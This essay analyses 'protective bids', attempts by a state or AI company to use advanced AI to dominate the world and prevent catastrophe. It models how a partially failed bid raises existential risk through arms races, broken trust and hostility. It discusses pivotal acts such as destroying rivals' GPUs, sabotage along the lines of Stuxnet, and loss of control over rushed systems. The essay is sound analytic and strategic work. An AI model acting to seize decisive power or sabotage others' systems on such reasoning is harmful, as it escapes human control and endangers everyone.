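# Failed bids for protective dominance and the danger they leave behind

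## What a failed protective bid is

A protective bid is an attempt by one actor, usually a state or an AI company, to gain enough power over everyone else to shield humanity from catastrophe. The idea comes from writing on advanced artificial intelligence. Several authors expect that the first group to build sufficiently capable systems could dominate the world, and some hope that a well-meaning group would use its position to prevent nuclear war or engineered plagues, or to stop others from building dangerous AI. Such a bid can also partially fail, which means that it frightens rivals into arming and obstructing it, falls short of control, and leaves the world more dangerous than if nobody had tried.

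In a hypothetical case, a large state announces a national AI project whose stated purpose is to inspect every large data centre and biological laboratory on Earth, with or without the owners' consent, once the systems are strong enough. Three years later its AI is the best in the world. The state can break into most foreign networks and design drones faster than any rival, but it cannot find every missile submarine, so no nuclear power has to obey. Meanwhile, two rivals have doubled their military budgets and begun their own AI projects. Saboteurs from one of them wreck the cooling plant of the project's main data centre. Both rivals walk out of talks on biological weapons that they had attended for decades. A new government in the bidding state quietly drops the promise of worldwide inspection and keeps the weapons. There has been no war, but there are no inspectors either, and an engineered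 plague is as easy to make as before.

### Why anyone would want a guardian

People wish for a guardian because some dangers grow with the number of people able to cause them. In an article on openness in AI development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) imagines a biotechnology that makes it cheap to engineer a microbe that ravages the natural environment, while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive. Where there are "many independent centres of initiative", he expects somebody to release it eventually, by accident, in a war, as blackmail or out of a wish for apocalypse. As an illustration, suppose each actor with the technology independently has a 1 per cent chance of releasing the microbe in a given year. The probability that nobody releases it that year is 0.99⁵, about 95 per cent, with five actors and 0.99⁵⁰, about 61 per cent, with fifty. The argument depends on some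 technology making attack far cheaper than defence. Bostrom presents the microbe as one possibility, and cyberwarfare and drones as others.

A multipolar world, in which several independent powers persist and none can control the rest, has no dependable way to stop this, but a singleton would. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself. A world government with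 independent space colonies within reach would not be a singleton, because it would still have to deal with outsiders. Any singleton could solve coordination problems on a world scale, such as ending an arms race that every participant would prefer to avoid.

One way to form a singleton is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's phrase for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that the technology needed changes over time, so one that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might be insufficient today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since a nuclear power can devastate almost any country on Earth and still be unable to govern it. The winner may have to be safe from every attack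 that exists and from those that others have yet to invent.

Some proposals stop short of a new world order. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He argues that because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, five other actors will be able to destroy the world with AGI two years after the first can. He gives no derivation for these figures. In his view, restraint among the leading developers would only delay the danger, so the first careful group must use its AGI for a "pivotal act", one very large task that stops everyone else from building a lethal system. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the processors on which AI runs. He presents it as a mild overestimate of the power required and says he does not advocate it.

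The wiki page *Pivotal act* on Arbital defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Copying fifty human researchers into computers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed would count, because they could work on AI safety for centuries while the outside world aged by days or weeks. Curing cancer would not count, because the race to build AI would continue. The narrower sense matters for protective bids, and it means a single action, taken with advanced AI, that stops all other groups from building dangerous AI. Critics dispute whether anyone should plan such an action. Even a successful one might not produce a singleton, because the states whose chips had been burned would still have their armies and would now have a grievance.

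Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and he did not assume it would be a good one. If a state goes bad, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers, but a singleton has no outsiders to do this. Bostrom also warned, in one sentence, that some ways of creating a singleton carry their own risks, especially if one nation tries to do it by force while its opponents still have significant powers. He added that trying to prevent a singleton could also require sacrifices and carry risks. He did not describe the world that an attempt to create one by force would leave if it stopped halfway.

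### Four ways for a bid to end

The possible endings differ in whether anyone gained control of the world and whether humanity suffered a permanent loss. A bid succeeds if the bidder gains control, or carries out a pivotal act, and the promised protection follows.

A protective bid ends in catastrophe if the attempt itself causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) that developers in a hurry may cut corners on safety and lose control of their systems, or that a state that fears losing the race may attack its rival first. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), published in a military journal, raises the possibility of a war between those who already have a working AI singleton and those still trying to build one. By Bostrom's definition,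 the first group would not yet have a singleton, because it had failed to prevent the threat, so this war would also be a catastrophe during the attempt. A bid also counts as ending in catastrophe if the bidder wins and then sets up a permanent tyranny.

The remaining bids fail without ending anything for good. Such a failure is harmless if it leaves the world no more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. Examples would be a project that runs out of money before any foreign government takes it seriously, or a bid that scares its rivals into a treaty. Bostrom gives some reason to think the second could happen. He points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks another shock of that kind could build support for global institutions.

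Partial failure covers the remaining cases, from a few years of extra military spending to a war that kills tens of millions of people but from which humanity can recover. These outcomes are always compared with what would have happened without the bid, which nobody can observe, and much of the disagreement about racing is about that comparison. Advocates of an American race for dominant AI commonly say, as Mateusz reports, that China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, most of the arming that followed an American bid would have happened anyway, and the bid would deserve little of the blame. But the bid would be the cause of that arming if China would otherwise have held back. How much partial failure adds to the total risk of a bid depends on how likely it is and how much it raises the chance of a later catastrophe.

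### The marks it leaves

Four kinds of damage distinguish a partial failure from a harmless one. The most visible is an arms buildup. Spending rises during any contest, so the sign of this damage is that military budgets, warhead numbers or the computing power reserved for military AI stay above their earlier trend after the bid has stalled.

Broken trust is harder to see than damage to institutions, because governments rarely admit that they trusted each other. It shows when a state turns down an arrangement that it used to accept on the same terms, such as advance notice of missile tests or a visit by foreign inspectors. Damage to institutions is on record when states withdraw from treaties, stop paying their dues or send delegations that block every joint text. The two rivals in the invented case did this kind of damage when they left the talks on biological weapons. Institutions can work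 even without much trust. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply in the late 1980s and still let each other's inspectors in, so a bid that ruined the inspectorate would do harm even where there was little trust to lose.

Entrenched hostility is hostility that continues after its cause is gone. The hostility is entrenched if the sanctions and war plans stay in place after new leaders take office and the project that alarmed everyone has ended.

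Each of these signs has other possible causes. A budget may rise because of a border dispute, and a government may leave a treaty to please its voters. The case against a bid is stronger when several signs appear soon after it begins, mainly among the states that had reason to fear it.

### How a bid stalls

The technology may fall short. Mateusz doubts that the United States could build AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage soon enough to justify the investment, and treats this as a separate question from whether such AI is possible in principle. Research might plateau, or developers might turn to narrower tools that earn more money. AI might also improve steadily on both sides and give neither a decisive lead. Advocates of racing answer that AI systems could do the research that produces their own, more capable successors, and that this loop, called recursive self-improvement,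 could turn a short lead into a long one. Mateusz replies that nobody knows what conditions would start such a loop or where it would stop. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also argues that neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, because that would take a breakthrough the leader could defend. The rapid progress of AI since Mateusz wrote has made a general plateau less plausible. It does less to resolve the doubt about a decisive lead, because several competitors can progress quickly without the gap between them changing much.

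The required lead may also be larger than it looks. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political results it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with Stone Age technology and have driven off everyone who tried to make contact. The wars are better evidence, since outsiders have little to gain from the island, as Mateusz partly concedes. The wars suggest that the size of a lead means little unless we also know how much the stronger side is willing to sacrifice to use it.

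Rivals may block the bid. They can start a matching project, sabotage the leader's, or attack if they believe the leader is about to succeed. Mateusz describes a scenario in which both sides grow stronger at about the same pace and neither dares to strike first. The result resembles the Cold War, with displays of force and proxy wars, any of which could escalate into a direct war fought with AI-enhanced weapons. A bid that fails this way can hardly be harmless, because the arms that rivals built up to stop it remain.

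A bidder may also have a usable lead but lack the will to use it. The United States did not launch a nuclear attack on Moscow in the 1950s or strike Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Mateusz sees this as significant evidence that it would not attack China to preserve a lead in AI, and concludes that a race for an advantage nobody will use is pointless. The inference is reasonable where the victim could retaliate or where great numbers of people would die. It is weaker for a state that could disarm its rivals without bloodshed, an option no government has ever had. A bidder could also hold back out of fear of the AI itself. According to Yudkowsky, no system that is safe only because it is weak could perform a pivotal act, so a bidder who refused to run anything stronger could not perform one. Foreign governments cannot see this reluctance and will prepare for the capability to be used, so a bidder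 who would never have attacked anyone can still set off an arms race.

In practice, a bid is likely to fail from a mix of causes. The state in the invented case could not find the submarines, lost its data centre to saboteurs and then elected a government with other priorities.

No bid of this kind made with advanced AI has yet ended, so all the evidence about partial failure is indirect. Some of it is argument from how states usually respond to threats. Game theorists work out when rivals would race, given assumptions about what each side wants, and strategists ask whether a rival would attack a project before it was finished. War games have people make the decisions in a simulated crisis, and surveys collect experts' guesses. The historical record includes the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb and it proposed international control of atomic energy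 in the Baruch Plan. It also includes large collections of wars and arms races, none of which involved AI. The closest current case is the contest between the United States and China, though people still dispute whether either government is making a bid.

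## How the partial outcome changes the calculation

Anyone weighing a protective bid has to combine its four possible endings into one estimate of risk. Suppose only existential risk matters, meaning the probability of extinction or an equally permanent loss over the next hundred years. This risk is r if the bidder holds back. A successful guardian lowers it to g, which is above zero because some dangers may be beyond a guardian's power. A partial failure raises it to r + d. The chances of success, partial failure, catastrophe and harmless failure are s, f, c and h, which add up to 1.

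With the bid, total risk is the average of the risks in the four endings, weighted by their chances:

risk with the bid = s·g + f·(r + d) + c·1 + h·r

The 1 stands for certainty, since a bid that ends in catastrophe leaves nothing more to lose. Because the four chances add up to 1, the risk without the bid equals s·r + f·r + c·r + h·r. Subtracting the risk with the bid from that sum gives the amount by which the bid lowers risk:

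reduction in risk = s(r − g) − f·d − c(1 − r)

The bid therefore lowers total risk only if s(r − g) exceeds f·d + c(1 − r). The chance of catastrophe adds c(1 − r) to total risk, rather than c, because humanity would have met the same fate anyway with probability r.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and are not based on evidence. Let r be 20 per cent and g be 5 per cent. Suppose the bid has a 40 per cent chance of success, 45 per cent of partial failure, 5 per cent of catastrophe and 10 per cent of harmless failure.

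An estimate that counts only success and catastrophe leaves out f·d, and so assumes that the most likely outcome does no harm. Success has a 40 per cent chance and removes 15 percentage points of existential risk, which lowers expected risk by 6 points. Catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance and adds 80 points, which raises expected risk by 4. With only these two outcomes counted, the bid seems to lower existential risk by 2 points, from 20 per cent to 18. But f is 0.45, so a d of about 4.4 points (2 ÷ 0.45) is enough to cancel the gain.

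Suppose a stalled bid leaves the great powers hostile and heavily armed for 50 years, and that this adds 0.2 per cent to the risk of existential catastrophe each year. Humanity's chance of escaping the extra danger is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90.5 per cent. Its chance of escaping the dangers it would have faced anyway is 80 per cent. If the two sets of dangers are independent, its chance of escaping both is 0.905 × 0.80, or about 72.4 per cent. Risk after a partial failure is then 27.6 per cent, which makes d about 7.6 points, and the bid raises total risk by about 1.4 points.

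| Ending | Chance | Risk in that ending | Points of total risk if d is 0 | Points of total risk if d is 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40% | 5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Partial failure | 45% | 20% or 27.6% | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Harmless failure | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total with the bid | 100% | | 18.0 | 21.4 |

### Models that leave partial failure out

Several published models leave out this outcome. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) asks when to switch on a superintelligent system that could protect humanity but might destroy it. Binder separates state risk, which builds up while the world stays vulnerable, from transition risk, which people take once to end that vulnerability. Suppose waiting a year adds 0.1 per cent of background risk and cuts deployment risk by a tenth. The largest deployment risk worth accepting is then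 about 1 per cent, because above that level another year of safety work removes more risk than it adds.

Binder assumes that every attempt to build the system succeeds. The defence is that a chance of failure does not change whether trying is worthwhile, so long as failure is not too harmful. That is correct when d is zero. In the example, success is eight times as likely as catastrophe, so the bid then lowers risk whether its chance of failing is 5 per cent or 95. When d is above zero, a high chance of stalling can make a bid harmful even if success is much more likely than catastrophe. In Binder's terms, a bidder that stalls has run the transition risk and arrived in a state with more risk than the old one.

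In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, so launching raises their life expectancy if the chance of universal death is below about 97 per cent. A partial failure would be like the patient surviving the operation in worse health. Adding that outcome would barely change Bostrom's answer, because he counts years of life for people now alive, and even a 40 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 560 years, compared with 40 without launching. The size of f·d therefore matters most to people who judge a bid by humanity's long-term survival, and least to those who expect the winner to end ageing and think nobody would do so without the bid.

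The omission also occurs in work on races between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe, but not for a race that nobody wins and that leaves both sides with more to fear.

### Where the added risk comes from

The idea behind d is the existential risk factor, a term from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) for a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe without being one itself. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that the way to measure such a factor is to imagine removing it and ask how far total risk would fall. He guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the risk over the next century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.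 He put the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points.

Partial failure fits the description of a risk factor well. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on Ord's book, quotes Ord as counting a breakdown of the international order as a risk factor and adding that even the threat of one may cause discord or panic. The notes also quote his examples of the opposite, existential security factors, including peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk. A stalled bid could both increase hostility and weaken those institutions.

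By Ord's figures, though, a d of 7.6 points is high. His one in six over a century averages about 0.18 per cent a year, so an extra 0.2 per cent a year would more than double the annual risk for half a century. Ord put the century's risk from AI at 10 per cent and from engineered pandemics at one in 30. A partial failure would have to raise both by about a third to add 4.4 points, and by more than half to add 7.6. Ord thought the strain climate change puts on governments might raise the biggest risks by something like a tenth. That would add only 1.3 points here, and the example's bid would still lower total risk. A standoff over AI could raise these risks more than climate change does, since it directly affects how carefully states build AI and whether they cooperate against plagues. All these figures, including Ord's, are guesses.

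Ord also doubts arguments that depend on two unlikely disasters coinciding, since two independent one-in-a-hundred events happen together only one time in ten thousand. That doubt has less force here if partial failure is likely and the dangers it worsens are already large, but more if either is unlikely.

Anyone who builds d up from parts can also count the same harm twice. If hostility makes both nuclear war and engineered plagues likelier, a war in which one side releases a plague may be counted under both. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how lesser conflicts could contribute to catastrophe, adding up separate pathways understates the total where they reinforce one another and overstates it where they share a cause, such as the spread of AI capabilities.

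### Recovery and second attempts

*What is existential security?* points out that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain if it continues for long enough. The size of d therefore depends heavily on how long the damage lasts. An extra 0.2 per cent a year for ten years gives a d of only 1.6 points, and the example's bid is still worthwhile. The gain disappears if the damage lasts about 29 years. If it lasts a century, d is about 14.5 points.

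Recovery can be quick in some respects. Wiblin and colleagues recount that Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct line between their governments after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because slow messages had been so dangerous. A failed bid might frighten governments into similar precautions. But a direct line does not reduce arsenals, so the part of d that comes from larger arsenals could outlast the part that comes from poor communication.

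A partial failure may also lead to another bid. In the example, risk after a partial failure is 27.6 per cent, so a guardian who reduced it to 5 per cent would remove 22.6 points instead of 15. If someone made a second bid at once, with the same odds as the first, and another partial failure would add the same yearly hazard again, the second bid would lower risk by about 2.3 points, even though the first one raised it. Including this second bid in the calculation reduces d from 7.6 points to about 5.3, which is still above the 4.4 that cancels the first bid's gain.

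The odds will probably worsen, however, because rivals who have faced one bid will be better prepared for the next. If the second bid had a 20 per cent chance of success, 60 per cent of partial failure and 10 per cent of catastrophe, it would raise risk by about 6.9 points, and d for the first bid would grow to about 14.5. A government that overrated its chances might still go ahead, because a guardian looks more attractive as the world becomes more dangerous.

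### The world as it would have been

The risk r is the risk humanity would face without the bid, which can differ a good deal from the risk it faced before the bid. Suppose existential risk is 0.1 per cent a year when a bid begins and 0.4 per cent ten years later, after the bid has stalled. If the spread of bioengineering would have doubled the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent without the bid, then the bid caused only 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3-point increase.

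The opposite mistake, judging a bid harmless because the risk has not risen, is easier to miss. If yearly risk is still 0.1 per cent ten years later, but the bid drove rivals away from a treaty that would have cut it to 0.05 per cent, then the risk is twice what it would have been without the bid.

Bostrom argues that every alternative to a risky AI venture has risks of its own. Even a pause in AI development could backfire, for example by shifting work to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states, or from civilian laboratories to military ones. If the bidder's restraint would have such effects, r should include them.

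### If a rival would bid instead

Defenders of a bid can argue that r is higher than it looks, because holding back leaves someone worse free to seek control. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed its work on AI, authoritarian countries would carry on. He is writing about AI development in general, but the argument is stronger for a bid for control, where losing could be permanent. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relays a Reuters report that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, made a similar argument, saying that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

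This reply can reverse the result. If the danger of a rival bid raises r from 20 to 25 per cent and d stays at 7.6 points, the possibility of success lowers total risk by 8 points, while catastrophe adds 3.75 and partial failure adds about 3.4. The bid then lowers total risk by about 0.8 points, whereas at 20 per cent it raised it by 1.4. With d unchanged, the bid lowers total risk when r is above about 23 per cent.

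The threat of a rival bid makes bidding safer than holding back only if the rival's bid would be more dangerous than the bidder's own. If the rival were certain to bid, with the same odds and consequences, r would rise only to 21.4 per cent, and making the bid would still add about 0.8 points of risk. The rival's bid would be more dangerous if the rival were more careless, or if its victory would mean a permanent tyranny that counts as an existential catastrophe. In the second case, a rival bid with the example's odds would carry a risk of about 59 per cent, and a one-in-eight chance of such a bid would lift r to 25 per cent. Much of the disagreement about holding back is therefore about how bad the rival's rule would be.

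The rival's choice may also depend on the bid. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a state project to build superintelligence is likely to provoke adversaries into threatening or using force, because such a system could undermine their nuclear deterrents. Mateusz warns that an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to answer. If the bid causes the rival's effort, the resulting danger counts towards d or c. Including it in r would credit the bid with preventing a danger it had caused. The bid could also make the rival's project less safe because, according to *Against racing to AGI*, racing undermines technical safety research.

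Holding back from a bid does not require giving up advanced AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, and wants democracies to stay strong enough to deter aggression, which requires far less than control of the world. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States could slow its frontier research and stay ahead, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not a research lead of a few months. By September 2026, Amodei himself had called on AI companies to slow down. If such a middle course is available, r should be the risk under that course, which may be well below the risk of stopping altogether.

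A middle course can still provoke a rival. Amodei's essay proposes denying authoritarian countries chips for a few years, so that democracies can build AI more carefully and still stay ahead. The Chinese experts Qi cites see both the American calls to slow down and the refusals to stop as attempts to contain China. If the Chinese government agrees, a policy that Washington considers restrained could provoke some of the same arming as a bid would, and r would have to include that arming too.

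## Arguments that a stalled bid does lasting harm

A government that arms purely for its own protection can still frighten its neighbours into arming. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. It arises because a government can count another state's missiles but cannot be sure what they are for, and no world authority will rescue it if it guesses wrong. Each side treats the other's precautions as a threat, and both may end up less secure although neither wanted a fight.

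Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when states cannot tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones and when attackers have the advantage. Even governments content with the status quo then tend to act aggressively. A protective bid meets both conditions almost by definition. An AI that can force a nuclear power to admit inspectors can also force it to surrender, so nobody outside the project can tell whether it is meant to protect or to conquer. The bid can work only if attackers have the advantage, because otherwise the nuclear power could refuse, so the circumstances that give a bid its best chance of success also make it most frightening to other states.

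This reasoning assumes that rivals act mainly out of fear. Jervis contrasted it with a model in which states are greedy and keep arming until deterred. Nazi Germany is the standard example of a state that no reassurance would have satisfied. A greedy rival would do most of its arming with or without a bid, and restraint might tempt it. John Mearsheimer and other "offensive realists" argue that any state will take an advantage when it can, since none can be certain of another's intentions. Scholars also dispute whether anyone can measure the balance between attack and defence. Before 1914 European strategists believed that attackers had the advantage, and the war proved them wrong. Rivals could misjudge a bid in the same way, so one that could never have succeeded may still start an arms race.

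### From fear to lasting damage

Rivals who expect the bidder to find their nuclear weapons can build more of them, hide them better or prepare to fire them sooner. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how autonomous weapons could destroy command posts very quickly and how better AI intelligence analysis could locate submarines and missiles. Even a false impression that a rival has such abilities could weaken deterrence. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear race of the Cold War are good evidence that frightened states arm. The claim that they would stay armed after a bid stalled is an inference from two facts: submarines stay in service for decades, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that a secret project has stalled.

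A bid for dominance damages trust because nobody could enforce the bidder's promise to rule gently once it had won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is especially plausible where a state cannot credibly commit in advance to not using AGI for domination. If the bid stalls, rivals know that the bidder was willing to seek power over them, but not whether it would have kept its word. Even a new government that disowned the project could not prove that it had destroyed every copy of the software. This argument is plausible, but it leaves open how long the distrust would last.

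Bids damage institutions by encouraging secrecy. A race rewards developers for hiding research that competitors could copy, and a bidder who fears sabotage has further reason to keep foreigners away from its data centres. Agreements on AI or biological weapons depend on openness about research and access to facilities. A bidder that turns inspectors away gives its rivals an excuse to do the same, and a treaty that nobody can verify loses much of its value. The incentive for secrecy is easy to observe in any competitive industry. Whether it would also wreck an existing treaty depends on how much that treaty relied on inspections, and on whether governments could keep AI out of disputes over the treaty.

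Entrenched hostility is the most speculative of the four. The political scientist Alexander Wendt regards the security dilemma as a social structure, made of shared beliefs that lead states to assume the worst about each other. If he is right, a stalled bid could leave officials with such beliefs for decades after the project ends. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related claim that writing about AI as a struggle for national survival helps to create the dangerous world it describes. The essay draws on work by Nathan Sears (2023), who argues that humanity failed to eliminate existential threats in the twentieth century because governments treated them as matters of national defence and neglected the common danger. Charles Glaser, another scholar of the security dilemma, objects that the dilemma comes from material conditions such as geography and technology. On that view, hostility should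 fade once the bidder's AI has plainly failed to threaten anyone.

### Harm from the intention alone

A bid may do harm long before it produces any results. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that an AI company causes damage merely by planning a pivotal act. He had in mind plans to shut down every other AGI project by force, for instance by hacking competitors and destroying their data, using tiny robots to wreck their chips, or threatening them until they stopped.

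Critch expected such a company to get on badly with outsiders, since its staff would regard everyone else as a future target. As the company grew, they would also suspect that new employees with more ordinary opinions might betray the plan. Employees who left would tell competitors about it, and those competitors, fearing for their property and even their physical safety, would race harder and take more risks. If the company did build a powerful system, its people would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

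Critch gives no example of an organisation where these predictions came true, and he could hardly have given one, since he thought the successful AI companies had no such plans. His claim that such plans would leak is the best supported, because researchers often move between AI companies. His claim that frightened competitors would race harder describes the security dilemma on a smaller scale.

A pivotal act could also be only partly completed. Sabotage would have to reach every competitor's systems, including offline backups, and past sabotage has fallen far short of that. By one estimate, the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a tenth of the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. An attacker that destroyed nine-tenths of its competitors' AI chips would leave the owners of the remaining chips with a grievance and a strong reason to hurry. The attacker's own government might also seize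 its AI and use it for other purposes.

Yudkowsky accepts such dangers because he thinks anything milder would only gain a little time, as he argued in *AGI Ruin*. Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that the world cannot let other projects run unchecked. But he denies that the first careful company must therefore act alone, because well before it had AGI, it could show influential outsiders what its systems could do and win their support for regulation. He even wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, as long as AI developers are not the ones planning to build them.

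Critch developed this alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, also from 2022. He still wanted humanity to change course, but through many acts by many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. He concedes that involving more actors makes coordination harder, but thinks this approach may be more practical and require less extreme risk-taking.

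In a comment under Critch's essay, Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused to take part. He explained that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a vague proposal only sounds less frightening. This is a good objection to this example, which would need worldwide coercion, but it does not show that the coercion would provoke as much fear no matter who was in charge. A state that helps run the network has less reason to arm against it than one that faces a single foreign owner.

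Another commenter argued that a slow, careful AGI project that waits for many institutions to agree may cause no disaster itself but still fail to prevent one. The commenter compared this to American regulators' decision to block early COVID-19 tests, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by limiting testing. A sceptic in the same discussion estimated a chance of about 2 to 5 per cent that a planned pivotal act would turn out to be the solution, and noted that people who think doom is likely by default have more reason to favour drastic acts.

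The arithmetic of partial failure supports the sceptic. If r is the risk of extinction without a pivotal act and d is the risk that a failed attempt adds, r + d cannot exceed 100 per cent. Someone who thinks humanity has a 95 per cent chance of dying out without a pivotal act must therefore believe that a failed attempt adds at most 5 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent can believe that it adds as many as 80. Critch and Yudkowsky could agree on every consequence of a failed attempt and still disagree about whether to make one.

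### If a decisive lead is out of reach

The same question arises for states. Mateusz divides the case for an American race into four claims:

- Some AI could, in principle, give a modern superpower a decisive strategic advantage (the theoretical thesis).
- It would be good for the United States to gain that advantage first (the hegemony thesis).
- The United States can build such AI under present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment (the practical thesis).
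- Trying to build it is America's best bet for making its values prevail, even if the attempt provokes its rivals (the race thesis).

Advocates usually argue for the race thesis and assume the rest. But a reader can accept that such AI is possible and that American leadership would be welcome, and still reject the race because the practical thesis is false. A race may also leave both countries worse off in absolute terms, even if the United States gains power relative to China.

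If the practical thesis is false, the United States may gain no lead, because research stalls or China keeps pace. A standoff between equals would be especially dangerous if a government put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, since there have already been many nuclear close calls and people do not understand how such systems work. Mateusz noted in 2025 that the United States and China had agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, but he feared that Washington might reverse the commitment. He also conceded that autonomous weapons might save lives by destroying targets more precisely.

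The United States might instead gain a lead too small for its purpose. It might be able to defeat China and all its partners in a war, but only with sizeable losses, or bargain from strength without being able to dictate terms. Mateusz expects the advantage to be brief, because China was close behind in AI when he wrote and could in time make its own chips. A vanishing lead may be more dangerous than none, since it presses the leader to act before the chance is gone and gives the follower a strong reason to hide its progress. These conclusions follow if no decisive advantage is available, but the argument includes no estimate of how likely that is.

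Mateusz cites America's failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to support the premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, draws the opposite lesson from the 1991 war against Iraq. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), recounts how an American-led coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost some 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

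In 1991 the coalition set out to drive Iraq's army from Kuwait, and it left the Iraqi government in power. In 2003 the United States overthrew that government within weeks, then spent years failing to control the country. A country with a technological lead can destroy an army far more easily than it can govern a population, and a guardian that has to know what happens in every laboratory needs something closer to government. But Mateusz has picked only failures. The United States occupied Germany and Japan after 1945 and remade their politics, though only after a total war. His examples show that a great advantage in power can be insufficient, but not how often it is.

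Past cases may also be a poor guide to what AI could do. *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a defence of the idea, argues that the lack of a past pivotal act is very weak evidence against a future one, because AGI would be a new kind of event. Amodei fears that advanced AI could break into any computer, pick out everyone who disagrees with the government and send drones to follow them. An occupier with those tools might not meet the resistance that defeated the Americans in Iraq. Unlike Mateusz's argument, which draws on past events, this reply depends on a forecast, because such tools do not exist on that scale.

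Mateusz also claims that the United States would not use force to keep a lead, citing its restraint towards Moscow and Pyongyang, both of which could have done terrible damage in return. But the United States has attacked states with less power to retaliate, invading Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. This record is consistent with a policy of avoiding attacks on states that can retaliate severely. Such a policy would protect China in the case Mateusz discusses, which assumes that the American lead is too small to remove China's nuclear deterrent.

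Sabotage by computer is harder to rule out, since many people attribute the Stuxnet attack on Iran to the United States and Israel. Mateusz replies that Stuxnet took years of preparation, and that much of this work, gathering intelligence and arranging the conditions for the attack, would be harder to automate with AI than writing the code. China also has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran, and would guard its AI projects closely. These are reasons to think an attack would fail, but a government might still attempt one, and a failed attack would create more hostility than no attack.

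### The case for bidding anyway

Aschenbrenner argues that the way to avoid a damaging stalemate is to win by a wide margin. "The free world must prevail over the authoritarian powers in this race," he writes in *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so whoever led by a couple of years could find an enemy's submarines, disable its missiles and destroy its armed forces without serious losses. If AI improved itself quickly enough, a lead of months could be enough. If the free world does not prevail, he fears, a dictator might gain the same power and use robot police to make his rule permanent.

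He dismisses an AI treaty as fanciful. In his view, the arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating, whereas an agreement to hold back on AI would be unstable because a few months of secret work might win everything. This argument depends on his forecast that a short lead would be decisive. If a short lead is worth little, so is cheating, and a treaty looks more feasible.

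Mateusz complains that most advocates of racing never explain how the race would end, but Aschenbrenner does. In his plan, once America is certain to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. America would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He hopes the offer would also avert a last-ditch attack on Western projects. But a rival has the strongest reason both to sign and to attack when it knows it is about to lose. It would also have to trust a guarantee it could no longer enforce.

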